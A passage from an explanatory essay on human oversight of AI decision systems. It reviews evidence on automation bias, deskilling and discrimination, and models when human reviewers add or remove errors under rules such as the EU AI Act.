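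Microsoft compared AI with individual physicians and did not test oversight. The system got roughly 50 of the complex cases wrong, and the study doesn't show how many of those mistakes a physician would have caught. A physician who could solve only a third of the cases alone might miss most of the mistakes, although checking a proposed diagnosis can be easier than finding one.

### What happens when the AI is wrong?

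Training may not protect people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical research, describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour AI course. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. Some got the model's normal suggestions, while others got suggestions with serious errors planted in three cases. The doctors who got the planted errors reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them. That is a poor sign for Article 14's aim of keeping overseers aware of automation bias.

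Experience seems to help more, at least with scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. Sánchez also describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

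| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right advice, then wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI, then false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 63.3%, then 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, then 24.8% | 60.0%, then 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3%, then 45.5% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

False alarms did not change the share of brain scans that very experienced readers called unremarkable, though nine readers is a small sample. The mammography figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated, it was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. Still, the differences between the rows are large, and a reader from any of them could satisfy a law that requires only a "trained" reviewer.

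Reviewers can also miss problems that the AI fails to flag. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included an unusually large share of AI errors in the test set, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic. Where a rule sends only flagged cases to a person, that person can't catch this kind of error.

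Other experiments found less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and neither group switched to wrong advice in more than 9% of cases.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors did little copying, but it doesn't show whether they noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

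Doctors may defer to people as readily as to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A second reviewer who already knows the first one's conclusion may therefore add little, which supports a strict reading of "separately" in the AI Act's two-person rule for face matches.

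### Do overseers keep their skills?

An overseer who stops a system often has to do its work herself. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined how well doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres worked without AI before and after it became routine, using only colonoscopies performed without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648).

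The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the fall. It is also the only direct evidence of lost skill that Sánchez found. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, so patients benefit while it is running. But if the loss of skill is real, patients depend on doctors who have become worse at working alone whenever the AI breaks down. A hospital could have its doctors do some procedures unaided to stay in practice, but those patients would go without the AI's help.

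### Does a reviewer prevent discrimination?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research arm, has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done in that task.

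About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the discriminatory one. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

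Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Reviewers can thus reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because they may reject the advice for unrelated reasons. A regulator could easily mistake a high override rate at a bank for evidence that reviewers are correcting the system's bias.

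In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, the researchers found that the interviewees put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight "alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination" and calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes. Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, so these effects may differ in size at a real employer.

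*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Participants made parole decisions alone, with AI, and with AI plus an explanation of its bias, and the explanations made the decisions fairer. Participants received the explanations while deciding, whereas the Joint Research Centre gave a general warning. The timing may matter, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

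### When reviewers did catch errors

Some of the best field evidence for human review comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical model, far simpler than today's AI, gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. A glitch fed the model wrong data, so some scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 referrals from before and after the model's introduction.

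The workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only around 30% of the others. The visits that followed suggest they were right. Of the families they visited in that range, social workers accepted more than half of the underscored ones for services, compared with 15% of the others.

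The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. The system labelled some high-scoring cases as mandatory investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. Some investigations of mislabelled cases may have been justified anyway, since the score was only one reason to visit a family. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and the researchers could not vary the workers' conditions as they would in an experiment.

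Few recent field studies are this direct. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening is much larger, but it tested the reading process as a whole. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two people. With AI, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, their workload was 44% lower, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. People using AI can evidently do better than people alone on a large scale. But the AI never decided alone, so the trial doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the readers corrected.

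### What helps a reviewer?

**Independent information.** Allegheny's workers could consider what the caller had said and open the county's records, which held the correct data even when the model did not. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered this a key reason for the workers' success. The reviewers of air-passenger matches, who rejected five in six, probably had a similar advantage. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment could also see the image, and many still accepted the wrong rating.

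Evidence therefore helps most when it makes the machine's output easy to check. A loan officer can check in a minute whether an applicant missed three payments, but has no quick way to check a claim that similar applicants tend to default. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch, and can increase it otherwise. This might be why the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explanations while the 2026 one associated them with larger gains over people working alone.

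**Time and workload.** Allegheny's workers had time to look at the records. Researchers disagree about how much time matters, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. More time therefore doesn't guarantee a better review. But nobody can read an applicant's payslips in four seconds, so a very short review time is still good evidence that the review was poor.

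In several experiments, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. This may partly explain the low rates among the cadets and the public. The finding also supports the stricter version of Colorado's August draft, which gave employers credit for judgments recorded in advance. But somebody then has to decide every case from scratch, so the employer saves much less by using software.

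**Feedback.** Reviewers can hardly improve if they never learn whether they were right, and the Italian and German professionals complained of getting no such feedback. It is especially hard to get in lending. A loan officer eventually learns which approved borrowers didn't repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, unless the bank lends to some of them anyway. She may therefore come to fear bad loans far more than wrongful refusals.

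**Authority and practice.** Allegheny's workers overrode about a third of the mandatory labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They had also done the job before the model existed and knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff who had only ever worked with a score would do as well. The researchers identified authority and experience as factors that may have helped workers catch errors, partly by talking to county staff, but did not test each factor separately.

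People may also be more careful when they have to answer for their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed a definition that brings many of these findings together. They argue that a person's oversight is effective if, and only if, she meets four conditions:

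- **Causal power.** She can change what the system does or what follows from it. A loan officer who can only add a comment to a refusal lacks this.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the system, the situation, her options and their consequences.
- **Self-control.** She can act on her own judgment and keep her attention on the task. An officer who is exhausted after 200 files might fail here even with full authority and all the documents.
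- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to do what the role requires and will make the effort.

The power and knowledge an overseer needs depend on the setting. Someone overseeing a surgical robot must be able to act faster than a loan officer reversing a refusal, but the loan officer may need to know more about the person affected.

Laws on oversight mostly neglect the last condition. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't require them to share the law's aims. The Joint Research Centre's participants knew that the generic AI could discriminate and were free to reject its advice. Many had their own preferences about gender and nationality, and those interviewed put their employers' interests first. An employer could train such people thoroughly and still get discriminatory decisions.

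Employers can influence intentions to some extent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that people are more likely to have suitable intentions if the job is motivating and satisfying. Pay and targets presumably matter too. A bank that rewards officers for the number of files they close gives them a reason not to open the payslips.

### How could a regulator test oversight?

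*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods for checking compliance with Article 14, from checklists to experiments. An auditor using a checklist might ask whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap and work in much the same way for a bank as for a hospital. But the 44 doctors in the trial could have met the training requirement on such a checklist, and the planted errors still misled them.

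In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while testers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and overrode the outputs that needed it. Testers could also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a score. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI in drug development, already treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct evaluation. Spanish firms could run such tests with AESIA's forced-error mode.

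The main drawback is the time this takes. Suppose the bank plants 50 bad scores and its officers catch 20. With so small a sample, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from just over a quarter to just over a half. The bank would need around 400 planted errors to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. If one score in ten is a planted error, the officers would have to review 4,000 applications, which would take 150 hours at two minutes and 15 seconds each. The bank would also have to count the good scores that officers wrongly overrode, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all the errors.

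A bank could probably spare 150 hours, but a small employer might not be able to, and it would also need someone who knows how to design the study. Results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues add that nobody knows how often to repeat the test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the methods by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. That would keep costs down, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. It would be safer to require an experiment wherever many people depend on the same system, and the cost per decision would be small.

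Testers also need to know which outputs are errors, but they may disagree about which ones are discriminatory. Fairness has several definitions, and a system can't always satisfy them all. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether an employer's overseer would have to accept the software provider's definition. They also think that only expert testimony can currently prove that automation bias influenced a decision. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by testing whether the AI changes overall outcomes, as the Joint Research Centre did. For example, the regulator could give the same applicants to reviewers with and without the AI and compare women's share of job offers in the two groups.

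## Do higher stakes call for more human involvement?

Testing overseers costs money, so a regulator has to decide which systems need it most, and the obvious choice is those that could do the most harm. Lawmakers have mostly applied the same reasoning to oversight itself. They assume that the more harm a wrong decision could do, the more strongly the law should require a person to take part in it, whether by acting earlier, reviewing more cases or having more power over the result. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), which proposes a risk-based framework, calls a human in the loop "essential" in high- or medium-risk contexts.

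The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk classes of systems, and the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks". The Colorado General Assembly excluded "low-stakes or routine decisions", such as scheduling and customer-service triage, provided they don't materially influence access to things like jobs or housing. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Colorado's August draft required a company to weigh the size and reversibility of the harm when deciding whether it owed someone a review.

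If a mistake would do more harm, it is worth spending more to prevent it. But paying a person to check each decision makes sense only if she removes more errors than she adds.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose a bank's software approves or refuses loans and a loan officer reviews every decision. The software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The officer reverses a wrong output with probability *d* and a right one with probability *f*. The final error rate is then:

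*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The part before the plus sign is the mistakes she misses. The part after it is the good decisions she spoils.

Suppose an officer reverses half of the software's wrong outputs (*d*) and 5% of its right ones (*f*). If the software errs 10% of the time, it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 applications. She fixes 50 of them but wrongly reverses 45 of the 900 correct decisions, which leaves 95 mistakes, or 9.5%. If better software errs only 2% of the time, she fixes ten of its 20 mistakes but wrongly reverses 49 of its 980 correct decisions, which raises the error rate to 5.9%. Her review now nearly triples the number of mistakes, although her skill hasn't changed. At these values of *d* and *f*, review adds more mistakes than it removes when the software's error rate is below about 9.1%, which is *f* divided by (*d* + *f*).

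These rates are only illustrative, and reviewers' measured performance varies widely. What matters is how the result changes when the stakes do. Let *L* be the loss from each error and *c* the cost of each review. Review pays when:

*L*[*ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*] > *c*

With the 10% software, the bracket is 0.005, or one fewer mistake for every 200 reviews. If a review costs €10, it saves money only if the average mistake costs more than €2,000. Reviews might therefore be justified for a mortgage but not for a washing machine bought on credit, as lawmakers assume.

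With the 2% software, the bracket is −0.039, so review causes an expected €78 of harm per application if a mistake costs €2,000, and €780 if it costs €20,000, not counting the officer's pay. Higher stakes increase the size of the review's effect but don't change whether it helps or harms.

*AI and Human Oversight* qualifies its claim by saying that the system may be unable to make "reliable, ethical, or safe decisions independently". Annex III of the AI Act has no such qualification, because it classifies a credit-scoring tool by its purpose, not its error rate.

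Under the formula, review reduces errors most when the software is worst. If the software erred 30% of the time, the same officer would cut the error rate to 18.5%, a far bigger improvement than in either earlier case, though a bank should stop using software that bad.

Higher stakes can still justify a better review. If more time and better evidence raised *d* to 90% and lowered *f* to 1%, the officer would reduce the 2% error rate to about 1.2%. How to improve the review depends on the job. Langer and colleagues suggest that overseers of driverless vehicles may need to stay vigilant for long periods, while those in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning.

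### When one kind of mistake is worse

Mistakes usually differ in how much harm they do, which the analysis so far has ignored. For example, an insurer might use software to approve or refuse treatment and have a clinician review only the refusals. If *e* is now the share of refusals that are wrong, *W* the harm from a wrong refusal and *A* the harm from a wrong approval, review is worthwhile when *edW* − (1 − *e*)*fA* exceeds *c*.

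If 2% of refusals are wrong and the clinician performs like the loan officer, review is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does at least 4.9 times as much harm as a wrong approval, leaving aside the cost of review. That threshold seems easy to meet in medicine. A patient who goes home too early after a hip operation may fall and break the other hip, whereas an unnecessary week in a clinic mostly costs money. California's rule that a clinician must make such refusals can therefore make sense even if it increases the total number of mistakes.

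This supports the assumption when the extra harm comes from the kind of mistake the reviewer corrects and her own mistakes do comparatively little harm. It doesn't if both kinds of mistake become more harmful in proportion. At a child-welfare hotline, failing to visit a child in danger could be fatal, but a needless investigation can also do a family serious harm. If both harms double, the ratio between them stays the same, and a reviewer who did more harm than good before will now do twice as much net harm.

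The relevant error rate is also the one among the outputs that reach the reviewer, which can be far higher than the system's overall rate. In the EU, reviewers rejected at least five in six air-passenger matches. If five in six matches are wrong, a reviewer with the same *d* and *f* does more good than harm unless missing a real suspect is over 50 times as bad as troubling an innocent passenger. Whether review is worthwhile then depends on that ratio, which some people might put above 50 for terrorism.

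The same reasoning applies to the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a face match, which lets either of them block it. If they work independently and each performs like the loan officer, together they stop 75% of false matches but also block nearly 10% of true ones. That is sensible for a football club if turning away an innocent fan is much worse than admitting a banned one. If two loan officers instead both had to agree before reversing the software, they would catch only 25% of its mistakes but wrongly reverse just 0.25% of its good decisions, and the 2% error rate would fall to about 1.7%. So adding a second person can help or harm, depending on whether both must agree to accept the software's result or to reverse it. Real reviewers will be less independent than this because they often share the same training and file.

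### What can a person add when much is at stake?

**Irreversible harm.** A mistaken choice does less harm if the other option remains open. An officer who holds fire can often attack later, so there is good reason to have a person confirm the target before an attack. When harm would be irreversible, human review should come before the decision takes effect, because a later appeal can't undo the harm.

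A pause can sometimes achieve the same thing, as with the suspension of adverse outcomes that the Colorado Department of Law proposed in August. But some decisions have no safe default. When a doctor treats a suspected stroke, giving a clot-dissolving drug may cause a bleed, while waiting may let brain tissue die.

**Unfamiliar cases.** Software with an average error rate of 2% can be wrong far more often for some groups. The nurse who moved to the country eight months ago probably belongs to one. A loan officer can read her payslips and foreign repayment records, which contain information the model lacks, so *d* is likely to be higher too. This is a good argument for having a person review her application, but a poor one for choosing which applications to review by loan size, because a €500,000 mortgage can be routine and a €500 loan can be unusual.

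A careless loan officer makes mistakes only in her own files, but a software fault can affect every branch. The formula treats each error separately, so it undervalues a reviewer whose discovery leads the bank to fix the fault for everyone. For example, if a fault would wrongly refuse 400 of 100,000 applicants and an officer catches the tenth case, the bank can correct the software and also protect the remaining 390.

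The bank can get this benefit without reviewing all 100,000 applications. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about four of the wrong refusals, and reviewers who noticed half of such errors would have roughly an 86% chance of catching at least one. Recognising the pattern from one file is harder. Officials in the Dutch benefits scandal could not have seen discrimination in a single file, so the bank should also compare results for different groups.

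**Dignity.** *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that most writing on oversight concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person affected by the decision. On this view, asking whether a judge exercises sound judgment with AI support is not enough, because a defendant sentenced to ten years by a very accurate machine could still object that nobody had listened to him.

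The model can include this as a benefit, *B*, of each review that gives the person a hearing. Review is then worthwhile if *B* exceeds the cost of the review plus the harm from any extra mistakes. *B* plausibly grows with the stakes, since most people care more about getting a hearing before being sent to prison than before being refused a store card. This may be the best reason for the assumption, because it doesn't require the reviewer to be more accurate than the machine.

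However, if review adds 39 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, some people are harmed so that everyone else can have a hearing. Review also doesn't give an applicant a hearing unless the officer speaks to her or reads something she sent. Nor does a hearing require unlimited power to reverse the result. The bank could let every applicant talk to an officer but allow the officer to overturn the software's decision only when she has evidence.

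*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses two tests for whether people remain in control. Under "tracking", a system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons. Under "tracing", that behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. A manager whom the company names as responsible fails the tracing test if they can neither understand nor change the system. High stakes are a good reason to insist that someone pass this test. An officer with two minutes per file may be a bad candidate, however, and that person could instead be the executive who approved the software.

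### Fast decisions, rare errors and better machines

Some decisions cannot wait for a reviewer. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so automatic emergency braking would be useless if the driver had to confirm it. A base under attack by a swarm of drones also has little time to respond, and US weapons policy allows automatic defences in that case. The cost of a review, *c*, includes the harm from delay, which in an emergency rises with the stakes. A rule that demanded more human confirmation as the danger grew would therefore add the most delay where delay does the most harm.

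Supporters of human control can reply that people can set limits beforehand and study the results afterwards. They can also ask who needs the decision to be fast. Card-fraud software has to block a suspicious payment within moments, but the bank can usually wait for a person to decide whether to close the account. It can also take an extra day to refuse a loan without hurting anyone.

Rare errors are a less obvious problem. Suppose the bank refuses 600 applicants a day and divides the refusals among three officers. If 2% are wrong, each officer sees four wrong refusals a day, but if only 0.1% are wrong, each sees one every five days. People searching for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, so *d* may fall as the software improves. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be both appropriately accurate and open to effective oversight, and greater accuracy can make effective oversight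 harder. Green refers to a related problem that engineers call the "ironies of automation", in which automation leaves people to handle the most difficult moments while depriving them of practice.

Employers can do something about this. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and tell the screener afterwards that the threat was fake. A bank could plant wrong scores in the same way if its software withdrew them before they affected anyone, although Spain's AI agency would allow planted errors only in test environments. Shorter shifts might help too. Langer and colleagues mention maximum durations for oversight work among the many things a compliance checklist might cover.

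The hardest objection concerns systems that are more accurate than their reviewers. Even then, a reviewer can help if she has information the system lacks. If the officer could reverse the software only when a document contradicts its data, she might catch 20% of the mistakes and spoil only 0.1% of the good decisions. That would lower the error rate from 2% to about 1.7%, whereas her earlier freedom to reverse whatever looked wrong had raised it to 5.9%.

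A rule that requires a written reason only for reversals is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to disregard an output in any particular situation. It also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends documenting the reason in both cases, though this adds paperwork.

Claims that software is more accurate also need checking. A bank rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its 2% may be an estimate based on the people it accepted. Where nobody can measure *e* well, a company shouldn't be able to avoid human review just by asserting that its software is better, and lawmakers shouldn't assume that the reviewer is better. If the software improves until no reviewer can spot its remaining mistakes, the case for reviewing each decision will rest on dignity and responsibility.

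### Alternatives to reviewing every decision

One alternative is the expert group's 2019 principle that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This is clearly right for the car's emergency brakes. In the loan example, better testing that cut the software's error rate from 2% to 1% would prevent ten mistakes per 1,000 applications without turning any good decisions into bad ones.

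Testing is less effective against conditions that nobody foresaw, such as a sudden rise in unemployment that makes old repayment data misleading. A company might also be tempted to test its software less because it employs a reviewer. That would be unwise unless the company had measured how often she corrects the software's decisions and how often she makes them worse.

Green wants government agencies to present this kind of evidence for public approval before they adopt an algorithm. They would also have to weigh how much discretion the decision needs against how far they can trust the algorithm. If a parole decision requires close judgment about a particular prisoner and the available tool is poor, it may be best not to use the tool. Agencies can easily overlook that option when a rule only requires them to add a reviewer.

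Green's proposal has the advantage of making the agency publish its evidence and expected catch rate in advance. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, a company could defend almost any oversight arrangement as the "best possible" one, and publishing in advance makes that harder. But Green designed the proposal for government. A private bank has no electorate to approve its software, so a financial supervisor would have to approve it instead, probably with less public debate.

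Sampling audits are one way to keep checking after approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system, to look for rubber-stamping. The bank could give 100 such refusals to a second officer without showing her the score or the earlier decision. If she would have granted 12 of the loans, the bank should find out why. Some of the 12 may be her own mistakes, but the bank could not have discovered these disagreements from a low override rate alone. An audit does little for applicants outside the sample unless the bank reopens similar cases, so it can't replace an individual right of appeal.

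Selective referral sends people only the cases the software is least sure about. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan applicants have short credit histories, and the software gets ten of those 50 wrong and ten of the other 950. The table shows what happens if the officer reverses half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, as before.

| | Files reviewed | Mistakes fixed | Good decisions spoiled | Mistakes left |
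|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Review of every application | 1,000 | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| Review of short credit histories only | 50 | 5 | 2 | 17 |

Selective referral also allows more time for each file. If the bank had enough staff time to spend two minutes and 15 seconds on each of the 1,000 files, it could instead spend 45 minutes on each of the 50, which would probably improve the officer's results as well.

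Researchers have long studied AI systems that refer a whole case to a person when the system is unsure. *When Should Humans Step In* (2026) proposes referring only parts of a case. An AI model assesses every factor, a person checks as many of them as the budget allows, and another model combines the answers into a recommendation. A human makes the final decision. In the nurse's case, an officer might check her employment abroad, while her income and debts are left to the software.

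Referral fails when the software is confidently wrong. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would presumably have sent few of them to a doctor for a second look. Random audits can find such errors, so a bank that uses referral should also audit some of the cases it doesn't refer. The bank also saves money by calling fewer cases uncertain, so a regulator would have to check where it sets the threshold. Applicants with unusual histories may also wait longer than others for an answer.

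Under the layered approach in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a person must act on each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects a vulnerable group, and otherwise monitors the system. A value threshold, such as €50,000 for a loan, is easy to check, but it would send an officer many large mortgages with perfect paperwork. The nurse's small loan would fall below it, although an officer could do the most good on files like hers.
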